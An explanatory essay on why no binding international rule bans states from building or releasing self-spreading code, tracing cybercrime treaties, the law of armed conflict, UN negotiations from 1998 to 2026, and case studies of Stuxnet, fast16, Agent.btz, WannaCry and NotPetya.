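# States' own offensive cyber programs and the absence of binding rules on self-spreading code

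## What is self-spreading code, and which binding rules against it are missing?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person having to pass it on. Worms have crossed borders since 1988, when an American graduate student released one that slowed thousands of machines on the early internet. Students and hobbyists wrote most of the early worms, and governments took up the technique later. Several governments now run offensive cyber programs, which are standing efforts to break into, spy on or damage other parties' computers. Two of the best-known worms, Stuxnet and NotPetya, came out of such programs.

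States have agreed treaties that ban or restrict landmines and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but none that forbids a government to build or release a worm in peacetime. Scholars and officials disagree about why no such treaty exists, even though Russia raised the danger of "information weapons" at the UN in 1998. Governments are now deciding whether to accept binding limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day), and whatever blocked a rule on worms may block those limits too.

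### Worm, payload and exploit

A law could regulate any part of malicious code. Tsagourias and Biggio (2022), in *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, distinguish propagation, payload and exploit. Propagation is how the code gets from its origin to its target, which can be as simple as an email attachment or a USB stick. The payload does the damage or the spying once the code is inside. The exploit supports both by using a software flaw to let the code in and then let the payload run.

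Suppose an office has two hundred computers, all with the same unrepaired flaw in their file-sharing software. A hacker who breaks in by hand has to run an exploit against each machine separately. A virus hides inside a document or program and spreads only when somebody opens that file or mails it to a colleague. A worm carries the exploit with it. It scans the network from the first machine for others with the same flaw, breaks into one and installs a copy of itself, and both copies then do the same. If each copy needs a minute to infect one more machine, the number of infected machines doubles every minute and the whole office has the worm within eight minutes. Any copy that can reach vulnerable computers outside the office can spread to them too.

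Up to this point the worm has deleted and stolen nothing. The payload does that, and it can be a disk wiper or a spying tool. Some worms have no payload, but they can still cause trouble because the copying uses up processor time and network capacity, as happened in 1988.

The distinction between a virus and a worm is not always clear. Stuxnet, which wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, could spread on USB sticks that somebody had to carry, and Tsagourias and Biggio call it a virus in one passage and a worm in another. Engineers generally count it as a worm because the person carrying the stick does not choose to send anything. For the law, the most important difference is how much control the attacker has. A hacker at a keyboard decides what to do on every machine, while a worm's programmer decides once, in advance, by writing conditions into the code, and must then accept wherever it spreads.

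### Criminal law, which binds persons

Some binding rules do exist, although people often say there are none. The most obvious example is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, known as the Budapest Convention after the city where states first signed it in 2001. It obliges each party to make certain acts crimes under its own law. Article 2 covers access to a computer system without right, Article 4 covers damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data, and Article 5 covers seriously hindering the working of a system. Article 6 covers making, selling or possessing tools for those offences, if the person intends that someone use them that way.

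The convention's drafters had malicious code in mind. Their explanatory report lists viruses and Trojan horses under Article 4, viruses that substantially slow a system under Article 5, and virus programs under Article 6. In 2013 the committee of the convention's parties agreed that it covers all forms of malware, an interpretation set out in the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019). Someone who writes a worm could therefore be prosecuted for entering each machine, altering data there, causing any serious slowdown that follows, and writing the worm itself.

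The treaty lets a party limit the data offence to cases of serious harm, which could exclude a worm that only spreads. A party may also opt out of most of Article 6. The committee's note on malware implies that such a party must still punish the sale or distribution of malware, but the treaty text requires this only for passwords and access codes.

The Convention on Cybercrime reached 82 parties in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). They include most of Europe, the United States, Canada, Israel, Brazil and Nigeria. China is not a party, and Russia helped prepare the treaty but never signed it. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’*, an August 2026 explainer from an independent Russian news outlet, traces the refusal to one article that Russian officials considered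 an infringement of their country's sovereignty.

None of this stops a government from building worms of its own. The convention requires its parties only to pass legislation, investigate offences and help each other's police. The offences also apply only to acts "without right". The Council of Europe's explanatory report says the convention leaves untouched conduct under "lawful government authority", including a government's acts to protect national security. A programmer who writes a worm in their own country on the orders of its intelligence service can therefore be acting legally there. The country where the worm lands may still charge the programmer, since the orders came from a foreign government, but the state that gave the orders has not broken the convention.

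The UN now has a treaty of the same type, the Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and states began signing in Hanoi in 2025. Its text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), closely follows the wording of the Budapest offences, including the phrase "without right". Article 9 covers interference with data, Article 10 covers interference with systems, and Article 11 covers the tools.

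This treaty is not yet in force. It will take effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatures and three ratifications in early December 2026. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have signed, but the United States has not. The three states that have ratified are Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, according to *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026) by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Russia, which started the process, has not yet ratified. Meduza reported that the Russian government plans to send the convention to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, by the end of 2026, with reservations whose extent is not public.

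Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol to the convention, and a UN committee will take it up in Vienna in January 2027. The Russian diplomat Grigory Lukyantsev, quoted by РАПСИ, described this meeting as the start of negotiations, while Propp calls it a meeting to consider negotiating. Either way, adoption will take time, because the convention must have sixty parties before their conference can consider any protocol.

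The proposed content of the protocol would not fill the gap either, because it concerns what people and companies may do. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reviews the proposals. Russia wants new offences that range from terrorism and extremism to arms trafficking and the criminal use of AI. China's list includes online gambling and the deliberate spread of false information with AI, along with possible liability for companies whose services criminals use. The European Union and its members want any new offence to be narrow and specific to computers. Lukyantsev called the convention the first universal treaty on information security, but that overstates the scope of a text about crime. Its article on sovereignty and non-intervention governs how states carry out their duties under the convention, such as gathering evidence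 abroad, and does not regulate their intelligence services.

### The law of armed conflict

In war, states themselves have duties, set out mainly in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state may attack only military objectives, and it may not use a means of attack that it cannot aim at such an objective or whose effects it cannot limit. The core of these rules is also customary law, so it binds the United States and Israel, which never joined the protocol.

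Tsagourias and Biggio apply the rule to malware. They regard code as inherently indiscriminate if, by its nature and design and in its normal use, it cannot be directed at military objectives, or if it has uncontrollable effects on civilians. A worm that nobody can aim is therefore already an unlawful weapon in wartime, whatever target its owners intended.

The law of war does not ban self-copying code as such. Whether a worm passes the legal test depends on what triggers its payload and on any harm the spreading itself causes, such as overloading a hospital's network. Two worms that spread equally widely through the same flaw can therefore get different results. A worm that wipes every disk it reaches fails, because its owners don't know whether the next disk belongs to an air-defence battery or a hospital. A worm that does nothing until it finds the control software of one particular kind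 of plant can pass. Tsagourias and Biggio put Stuxnet in this second group because it deactivated itself when it did not find its target and, in their judgement, did no real damage to the other computers it entered. They recommend that states build in a way to track the code and shut it down, plus a self-destruct function, partly so that nobody else can reuse the weapon.

How much harm counts is less settled. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, treats loss of function as damage only if someone has to replace components or reinstall the system. Shamoon deleted data from more than 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but Tsagourias and Biggio conclude that this malware would not be a weapon under the manual's definition. They think the definition is too narrow and would include code that only disables a system. If the manual is right,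 much of the law just described might not apply to a worm that only erases data.

One duty in this body of law applies even before a war starts. Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article requires only this review, so a government that concluded its worm could not be aimed would have no duty under Article 36 to delete it. Some parties to the protocol hold no reviews, and those that do rarely publish them. Reviewers of a worm also seldom know which networks it will pass through, so they cannot test its path. Tsagourias and Biggio take these reviews seriously but still call them a weak form of regulation.

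### Voluntary norms and the missing rule

UN member states have also endorsed voluntary peacetime norms, including one against knowingly damaging another country's critical infrastructure, but a government does not break the law merely by ignoring one. The meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* shows that delegates discussed the norms and international law as separate items in July 2026, at the first substantive meeting of a new permanent UN forum.

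The UN Charter's ban on the use of force and the older rule against coercive intervention in another state's affairs still apply in peacetime. A worm that blew up a refinery would probably violate the Charter, but governments disagree about lesser damage. Whether an operation breaks either rule depends on what it did to a particular country, so a state can write a worm, keep it for ten years and even release it on foreign networks without necessarily violating either.

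No binding rule prohibits states from developing, stockpiling or releasing self-spreading code in peacetime. The only rule on development is the duty to review new weapons, which concerns their use in war. None of the rules above requires a government to give up a finished worm or the exploits inside it. A state may be answerable for the consequences of releasing self-spreading code, but no rule forbids the release itself.

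A rule against self-spreading code would also fit poorly with existing ideas about cyber arms control. Tsagourias and Biggio point out that if the payload is what turns malware into a weapon, a treaty should concentrate on payloads and leave propagation and exploits largely alone. A rule on self-spreading code would instead target propagation, so it would cover a worm with an empty payload but not a devastating one-off intrusion carried out by hand. They also warn that payloads, propagation and exploits are very hard to separate in practice, since the same technology can serve all three.

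Explanations differ as to why nobody has adopted the rule. The state-interest explanation is that the major powers declined limits because they valued their own offensive tools more than the protection a treaty offered. A rival explanation is the difficulty of attribution (establishing who was behind an attack) and verification (checking whether a party keeps to an agreement). Another is that private firms own most of the networks, so governments could not simply bargain over them as they do over missiles. Some think worms hurt too few people to create the pressure that produces treaties. Others think incident response teams, groups of technicians often called CERTs, contained and repaired the damage quickly enough that governments could leave the matter to them.

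## What limits were proposed, and how did the major powers answer?

Russia made the first proposal. On 23 September 1998 its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, warned the UN Secretary-General about "information weapons" and "information wars", by which he meant one country damaging another's information resources and systems while protecting its own. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, forwarded the warning, which the UN circulated as his *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998). Ivanov conceded that the threat might still be only potential, but he thought such weapons could have effects comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, and he wanted governments to act before an arms race started.

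The letter came with a draft resolution for the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that handles disarmament and international security. Russia mainly wanted the resolution to invite governments to send in their views on a few questions, including whether it would be advisable to develop legal regimes that stop states from developing, producing or using "particularly dangerous forms of information weapons". Russia did not say which forms it had in mind. The draft did not propose a ban on cyber weapons, and a General Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding.

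### How the prohibition disappeared

Even that question lasted less than six weeks. On 2 November Russia submitted a revised draft, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998). The Assembly adopted a resolution on these lines in December 1998. A year later it put the same questions to governments again in resolution 54/49, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999). Side by side, the three texts look like this:

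| | Russian draft, September 1998 | Revised draft, November 1998 | Resolution 54/49, December 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Comparison with military uses of information technology | No mention | No mention |
| Military use | A question about the use of information technology for military purposes | A question about "issues of information security" in general | The same general question, plus a mention of "both civilian and military fields" in the preamble |
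| Terms to define | "Information weapon" and "information war" | "Basic notions", including unauthorized interference and misuse | The same as in November 1998 |
| Legal question | Legal regimes to prohibit particularly dangerous information weapons | "International principles" to make global systems more secure | The same as in November 1998 |
| Monitoring | An international centre to watch for threats | No mention | No mention |
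| Terrorism and crime | Measures to combat both | Principles to help combat both | The same as in November 1998 |

The revised text dropped the references to weapons and the monitoring centre but kept those to terrorism and crime. From November 1998, the UN no longer asked governments directly whether they should limit their own arsenals.

The revision also removed a reference to non-interference in states' internal affairs and added a hope for better "circulation of information in the global community". Both changes would make sense if some governments already suspected that Russia wanted control over what people publish as well as over code.

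*International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, from the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, attributes the change from "legal regimes" to "principles" to objections from mainly Western countries, including the United States. The original wording it gives is milder than the September draft, since it mentions legal regimes to keep global systems secure but contains no prohibition. The November document is labeled "Rev.1", so Russia must have tabled another version before it, which may be the source of the milder wording. If so, Russia had already dropped the prohibition by the time of that dispute, and Western governments were objecting to the word "legal".

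The United States answered publicly in 1999, in a written reply that the Secretary-General published alongside those of other governments. It said that formulating overarching principles on information security was premature. By then nobody was asking about a prohibition, so the United States was refusing the softened version of the proposal.

In August 1999 the UN's disarmament department and UNIDIR, its disarmament research institute, held a private meeting in Geneva for more than 60 participants from over 40 countries. UNIDIR's summary, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), is blunter than the resolutions. According to it, a small number of major powers had built up their capabilities for information operations and objected to limits on them. These powers wanted to stay free to use the capabilities without being vulnerable themselves, while states that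 felt vulnerable wanted multilateral limits. The summary names no country and gives the organisers' reading of a closed discussion, so it is weaker evidence than a government's own paper. The Pentagon's lawyers advised against new treaty talks that year and gave their reasons in writing.

Not all the participants saw arms control as the answer. The summary found that existing approaches to arms control were unlikely to work against states' capabilities or the spread of those capabilities to other groups. Many participants, though not all, thought the existing laws of war could be adapted to cover the problem.

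### Expert groups, codes of conduct and draft treaties

The UN then assigned the subject to small groups of government experts. Tikk, in *Cyber arms control and resilience*, counts five of them between 2004 and 2017, with 15 members at first and 25 by the end. The first group, under a Russian chair, could not agree that states' use of information technology might threaten international peace. Cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and during the war between Russia and Georgia in 2008 changed that, and the next three groups each agreed on a report, in 2010, 2013 and 2015.

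The 2013 report stated that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with computers. That statement has shaped the argument ever since. Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, later described it as a victory for a US-led coalition. The United States also saw it as a reason not to negotiate a treaty, because a treaty would add nothing if the law already covered cyber operations, and opening talks would suggest that there was a gap. Russia accepted the statement too, but held that the law would need additions.

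In 2015 the experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure and one protecting incident response teams. The Russian foreign ministry welcomed the report and stressed that new norms could follow.

Russia and China submitted a code of conduct in 2011 with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. States that adopted it would have pledged not to "proliferate information weapons", but adherence was to be voluntary. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the four in submitting a second version in 2015, which left out that pledge. Tikk reports that both codes gained little support.

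Russia also presented three versions of a full treaty, the Convention on Ensuring International Information Security, in 2011, 2021 and 2023. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria co-sponsored the latest one. According to PIR Center's summary of its main provisions, the 2023 version would forbid states to use or threaten force against one another's information infrastructure, to interfere in one another's internal affairs by computer, and to make unfounded accusations about cyberattacks. The summary lists no ban on developing or stockpiling cyber tools. Russia had asked about prohibiting the weapons in 1998, but by 2023 it was mostly proposing to regulate how states use them.

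The fifth UN group of experts ended in 2017 without a report because its members could not agree on how international law applies. In 2018 the General Assembly passed two competing resolutions. Russia's resolution set up a working group open to every UN member. The United States opposed it and sponsored a resolution creating a new group of experts. Tikk describes the Russian track as aiming at binding instruments and the American track as staying with voluntary norms in peacetime. She also points out that neither country wanted to give any further guarantee about operations below the level of the use of force, which include most of what states do to each other's computers, such as spying and deleting data.

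Both tracks produced reports in 2021, and a second open working group then took over. It held eleven sessions under Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, records that members adopted the group's final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 and agreed on a permanent forum, now called the Global Mechanism. Many delegations disliked the changes to the report's legal passages, and Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory, noted complaints that references to humanitarian law had been removed while minority proposals for new binding conventions remained.

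### The answers in 2026

At the Global Mechanism's organizational session in March 2026, delegates argued over who should choose the people steering the forum's two thematic groups. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* lists the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Egypt and Nigeria among those content to let the chair choose them. Russia objected, with support from Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba. Global Partners Digital (2026) reported that Russia also insisted on consensus for everything the thematic groups do, including their agendas and recommendations.

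EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that a consensus rule gives any state a veto in practice. Russia can use that veto to stop Western proposals, but the United States can also use it to stop Russia's convention.

The first substantive session followed on 20–24 July. The agenda item on international law expressly included the possible development of additional binding obligations, and delegates debated it on 22 July. The main record is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Russia called the voluntary norms clearly insufficient and wanted to make them legally binding. China said that states should conclude a new legal instrument and that Russia's convention was a very good basis for discussion. Algeria, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela also asked for binding rules, while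 Nicaragua wanted to keep the option open.

Iran's delegate made the sharpest argument, saying that if existing law were enough for every problem with information technology, states would not have needed to negotiate a convention on cybercrime. This is a fair reply to the view that no new treaty could be useful, but it is weaker support for a treaty on states' own operations, which the cybercrime convention does not regulate.

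The American delegate said existing law "remains fit for purpose" and that the United States would not support language suggesting a need for new binding obligations. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, the delegate called attempts to reopen the legal debate a "stalking horse for treaty-making". Israel, South Korea and Ukraine also rejected a new instrument. France called the question secondary and remarked that the keenest supporters of a new treaty were violating existing law. Ireland said calls for new binding rules would be premature, the same objection the United States had raised 27 years earlier.

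The United Kingdom's delegate said that states have the right to use cyber capabilities within the limits of international law, just as they do in other domains.

Many countries belonged to neither camp. Brazil saw no contradiction between applying existing law and eventually adding special rules for cyberspace. Cameroon and Malawi would consider new obligations if states first showed that existing law had real gaps. The Pacific island states asked for patience. Kiribati explained that it had sent three people to the session, one of whom would also have to draft the country's legal position. The cybercrime convention negotiations had taken three years and nearly all its delegation's capacity, and had left its networks no better defended. Kiribati, which has no cyber arsenal to protect, said that it was not against binding rules but wanted help with the existing law first.

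The supporters of a treaty also disagreed on what should come with it. On the previous day Cuba had asked for an instrument with permanent monitoring, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. Russia objected even to a voluntary checklist for the existing norms if it became a way for some states to report to others, which it called contrary to the UN Charter. Other governments would probably have little confidence in a binding treaty that ruled out such reporting.

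### No state proposed a ban on worms

No state is on record as proposing a ban specifically on self-spreading code. The texts from 1998 to 2023 address information weapons, hostile uses of technology, or attacks on infrastructure, and none bases its rules on whether a program copies itself. In July 2026, the states that wanted a binding instrument did not ask for such a rule either.

Some proposals would have covered worms along with much else. In 2015 a group of Russian military officials listed what they regarded as information weapons, and Tikk reproduces the list. It puts computer worms in a category of "software weapons" with viruses and Trojan programs, while other categories contain radio jammers and hardware with hidden access. A treaty that used this list would have covered every worm a state might build, but also most of electronic warfare, so a government could have had many reasons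 for refusing it that had nothing to do with worms.

Under one of the voluntary norms of 2015, states should prevent the spread of malicious software and harmful hidden functions. "Spread" here refers to tools passing from one owner to another, as when a criminal group gets hold of an intelligence agency's exploit. A government that kept its worm secret and released it only against an enemy could say it had respected this norm.

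Private authors came closer than governments did to proposing limits on self-spreading code. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, argued for a treaty in *Cyber War* (2010), written with Robert Knake. Clarke had been among the officials who turned down Russia's early proposals, but he had since changed his mind about cyber arms control. The treaty would have banned first-use cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure and stopped states from planting destructive code in one another's power grids and railways in peacetime. It would still have allowed spying. Because these limits concerned an attack's target and timing, they would have applied equally to a worm that left destructive code in a power grid and a hacker who planted it by hand. They would have allowed a worm that only collected documents.

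In a June 2012 essay arguing for cyberwar treaties, the security technologist Bruce Schneier came closest to proposing a limit on self-spreading code. He thought a complete ban on cyber weapons was a good goal but almost certainly unachievable. As more realistic steps, he suggested a promise not to strike first, a ban on unaimed or broadly targeted weapons, and a requirement that weapons destroy themselves when hostilities end. This narrower ban would clearly have covered a worm that damages whatever it reaches, but not one as narrowly aimed as Stuxnet, so states could have kept using self-copying code if they controlled it well enough. Schneier admitted that enforcement would be difficult.

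Neither author's treaty reached a negotiating table, and the same goes for the digital Geneva Convention that Microsoft suggested in 2017.

In the July 2026 debate, the International Committee of the Red Cross came closest to proposing a limit on self-spreading code. Its delegate asked states to consider whether existing law gives enough protection against "increasingly autonomous" cyber capabilities or whether additional limits are needed. A worm is a simple example of one. The day before, China had asked for new norms on the security risks of frontier AI models, but it did not propose a rule on self-spreading code.

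The major powers declined a series of limits that were broader and vaguer than a ban on worms, including some that were not even binding. Nobody proposed a ban on worms itself. The powers' reasons for declining the broader limits may also apply to a narrow rule on self-spreading code, but the diplomatic record cannot show this directly, so it is at most indirect evidence for the state-interest explanation.

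### The dispute over content

One reason Western governments give for their refusal is that Russia and China want to control speech. Western officials usually use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion. Russia and China use the term "information security", which also covers protecting a society from harmful information. A newspaper article that embarrasses a government could count as a threat in that sense.

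In a submission that the UN published in August 1999, Russia counted as information weapons both the means of damaging computer systems and "the mass manipulation of a State's population" to destabilize society. Participants at a meeting in Geneva that month were already arguing over whether to discuss only networks or also the content that crosses borders on them. The 2011 code of conduct asked states to cooperate in curbing information that incites secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability. Russia's latest draft convention lists the spread of information that harms a state's spiritual, moral and cultural foundations as one of the main threats.

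People who worry about censorship have good reason to reject texts like these, because a binding version could give a government a legal claim against a foreign broadcaster, or against another state that let its citizens publish criticism online. Western states had more reason for suspicion after the cybercrime negotiations, where, according to Meduza, Russia wanted that treaty to cover offences such as extremism and subversion too.

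The order of events in 1998 counts against the idea that concern about content alone produced the refusal. Ivanov's letter defined information war as damage to another country's resources and systems, with no mention of public opinion. Russia's wider definition appeared in print only the following year, long after the prohibition had been dropped. The timing does not settle the matter, because the September draft referred to non-interference in internal affairs, which a suspicious reader could take as a hint about content, but the sentence that was removed was about weapons.

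A treaty could also have restricted code without restricting content. The Russian officers' 2015 list contains hardware, software and electromagnetic devices but no propaganda. In the cybercrime negotiations, Western states first opposed the whole project, then joined and got most of the speech offences removed, and many have now signed the resulting treaty. They could have taken the same approach to information weapons by offering a narrow treaty on destructive code and challenging Russia to accept it, but none did.

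American officials have also given reasons for rejecting a treaty that would apply even if it didn't mention content. Ford (2020) gives the fullest statement of these reasons in *International Security in Cyberspace*. He argued that nobody can define a cyber weapon without either banning useful technology or missing whole categories of weapons, that nobody has found a workable way to verify a ban, and that private parties own the same tools as states. He then added that rejecting arms control was "especially important" because Russia and China were using its language to justify control over political speech. By his account, the United States would have refused a treaty even without the dispute over content, but the dispute made it more determined.

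An official paper does not prove motive, and Ford had an interest in presenting the refusal as a matter of practicality and principle. The case against the content explanation also has a weakness. After 1998, Russia and China kept putting code and content into the same texts, so Western governments never had to accept or reject a proposal about code alone. Some of the smaller governments might have accepted one.

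The voluntary norm on critical infrastructure is the closest test of whether Western governments rejected the proposed rules because of their content. It covers damage to facilities such as power stations and hospitals, and it gives no government a right to censor anyone. The United States has endorsed it for more than a decade and urges other countries to follow it. In July 2026 Russia proposed making the voluntary norms binding, and the United States refused any new binding obligation. Objections to content can explain why Western governments rejected the codes of conduct and draft conventions as Russia and China wrote them, but not why the United States will not accept as law an infrastructure rule it already supports as a norm.

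## Which states built self-spreading code, and what did it do for them?

State interest explains the absence of binding rules only if the tools were worth keeping. Most of the public evidence on what self-spreading code has done for governments comes from five worms. Two attacked nuclear programs, one got into US military networks, and two spread worldwide in 2017.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet's target was Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The computers that program industrial controllers often have no internet connection, and sometimes no connection to the rest of the building either, so a hacker abroad could not simply log in. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security firm Symantec, infers a likely route from the worm's features. In that scenario, someone, perhaps a contractor, brings in the first copy, the worm spreads through the local network,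 and a USB stick carries it to a programming computer that is not on the network. No operator could send it commands there, so its makers had to build the whole sabotage routine into the code beforehand.

The worm's payload was far more selective than its spread. The journalist Kim Zetter told a US House subcommittee in July 2025 that the payload activated only where the worm found a particular model and number of controllers attached to particular other equipment (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026).

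The worm spread much further. By late September 2010, Falliere and colleagues had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 countries. Zetter told Congress that the worm had reached "millions" of machines, but said nobody knows the exact number. The lower figure is an actual count, but it includes only computers that could contact the attackers' servers, so the true total must be higher.

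Stuxnet may have spread into the Natanz plant from outside companies, although people often describe it as having escaped from the plant. Each copy kept a record of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec researchers used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The Russian security firm Kaspersky later identified the five as industrial companies, including suppliers of control equipment. It looks as though the attackers infected firms around the plant and waited for the worm to spread into it. The worm also spread elsewhere through the same business contacts.

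McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that an earlier version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through infected project files for the control software. Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet in Iran that year. With a person on the inside, the attackers had less need for code that spread by itself. The 2009 and 2010 versions had more ways to spread, and a Belarusian company noticed one of them in June 2010.

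The March 2010 version accounted for 69 percent of the infections that the Symantec researchers traced, but the almost identical April version spread much less. Where the attackers planted a copy may therefore have mattered as much as how they wrote it, so the extra spreading may not fully explain how the operation was exposed.

No government has formally admitted to making Stuxnet. Meyer notes in *Cooperative Measures for International Cybersecurity* that the attribution to the United States, probably with Israel, comes from leaks to the media. Most specialists now treat the attribution as settled, and Zetter states it as fact.

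### fast16

Until 2026, Stuxnet was the oldest known case of a state using a worm for sabotage. In April of that year, SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) disclosed a worm whose main program dates from August 2005. SentinelLABS found that it falsified the results of engineering software, but wasn't sure which calculations it targeted. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* identified them as simulations of high explosives compressing uranium, as in a nuclear weapon. An engineer would have seen less pressure in the uranium than the simulation had produced, and might have concluded that a working design had failed.

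The fast16 code infected the other machines on the network for an unusual purpose. If someone distrusted one computer's answer and ran the calculation again on another, the second answer would probably be wrong in the same way.

Its makers also tried to keep it inside that network. Symantec found that the worm checked whether each new machine had a local address before copying itself there, and would not install itself where it detected any of 18 security products. Researchers do not know how far it spread. They have a single sample, which somebody uploaded to a public malware database in 2017, and no victim has come forward.

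The evidence of who wrote fast16 is thinner than for Stuxnet. It starts with instructions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave its hackers for handling somebody else's malware on a target's computer. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them in 2017. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on", which suggests that the NSA knew the tool and considered it friendly. Schneier (2026) says in *Fast16 Malware* that it is probably American, while Zetter says it could be the work of the United States, Israel or another ally. She quotes the physicist David Albright, who thinks the target was Iran but cannot rule out North Korea or Syria.

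SentinelLABS dated fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, which is right only if one counts from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Antiy, a Chinese security firm, disputes that count in its response, *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, and sees the disclosure as part of an American campaign in the Middle East. Antiy has an obvious interest in the dispute, but Zetter makes the same correction. Stuxnet's makers registered internet domains for it in November 2005 and tested the sabotage in the United States early in 2006. The two worms were probably parallel projects, and fast16 may have gone into use about two years before Stuxnet.

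These dates matter for the state-interest explanation because the United States was already resisting limits in 1999, but no known state worm dates from before 2005. Antiy dates the NSA's dedicated hacking unit to 1998, so the United States may well have had an offensive cyber program to protect. If so, it was protecting either other kinds of tools or worms that nobody has found.

### Agent.btz

Agent.btz also travelled on USB sticks, but it was designed for spying. In 2008 it got into networks, including classified ones, at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that the breach began when someone put an infected stick into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East.

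A worm like this lets a spy get into a network that has no outside connection and bring information out. The worm saves the information on a USB stick, and it gets out when someone next plugs that stick into an internet-connected computer. In 2015 Kaspersky described another worm, which it called Fanny, that used USB sticks in both directions to map isolated networks. Kaspersky traced Fanny to the Equation Group, a hacking group widely believed to be the NSA. American and foreign spies evidently used the same technique at about the same time.

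The attribution of Agent.btz is the least certain of the five. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming one. Press reports pointed to Russia, and Kaspersky later found similarities with the tools of Turla, a group that the US Justice Department ties to Russia's Federal Security Service. But Kaspersky warned that later programmers could have copied the shared features from published analyses. *Wired* reported in 2010 that some people involved in the clean-up doubted that the infection was a deliberate attack on the Pentagon.

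Whoever released Agent.btz could not recall it, and Kaspersky still found it on about 13,800 computers in some 100 countries in 2013. Lynn called the infection a turning point in American cyber defence, and it gave the Pentagon a reason to set up Cyber Command the year after the infection. If Russia was responsible, it helped its main rival build a stronger cyber force.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

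WannaCry was ransomware that encrypted a victim's files and demanded money for the key. Early in 2017, its makers used it against a handful of organisations. According to Symantec, those versions spread within a victim's network using stolen passwords. In May the makers switched to EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows file sharing that the Shadow Brokers had leaked the month before. Infected computers could now break into others across the open internet, and within days WannaCry had reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Because the rest of the program had hardly changed, comparing the versions gives some of the clearest evidence available of what self-spreading adds.

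The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the WannaCry worm, and US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018. North Korea denies involvement. If it was responsible, it gained very little from such a widespread attack. Victims paid roughly 140,000 dollars in the first months, and the attackers had no reliable way to tell who had paid. This makes it plausible that the worm was released by accident or before it was finished. The victims included the Russian interior ministry, where it infected about 1,000 computers, and many universities and petrol stations in China, North Korea's most important ally.

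NotPetya followed in June 2017. According to a 2020 US indictment, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, released it through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine use for their taxes. It then spread using two leaked exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected from infected computers. The ransom demand it displayed was a pretence, because the attackers had no way to restore the data. Russia denies responsibility.

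Self-spreading code let the attackers move faster than any team of human operators could. In his 2018 account of the attack for *Wired*, Andy Greenberg reported that it took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds.

NotPetya left Ukraine through the private connections between multinational companies and their Ukrainian branches, not by searching the open internet for victims as WannaCry did. Greenberg found that the Danish shipping company Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa, and this was enough to bring down its network worldwide. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, also reported an attack.

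Most of the infected computers were in Ukraine, so the country was probably the intended target. It is less clear how much the GRU cared about infections elsewhere. The security firm ESET found that the back door in M.E.Doc collected each company's registration number, so the attackers could have identified their victims and chosen among them. They released the worm anyway, which suggests that they accepted the wider damage, or at least did little to prevent it.

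### What a worm costs its owner

The cyber policy scholar Lin points out in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* that attackers can often use a cyber weapon only once, because using it tends to reveal the flaw it depends on, which somebody then repairs. A worm is more likely to be discovered because each copy gives outsiders another chance to notice it. Stuxnet used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet repaired. Within three months of the worm's discovery, Microsoft had fixed two and was working on the others. Nobody outside the secret services appears to have understood fast16 for two decades, and keeping it inside one network must have helped.

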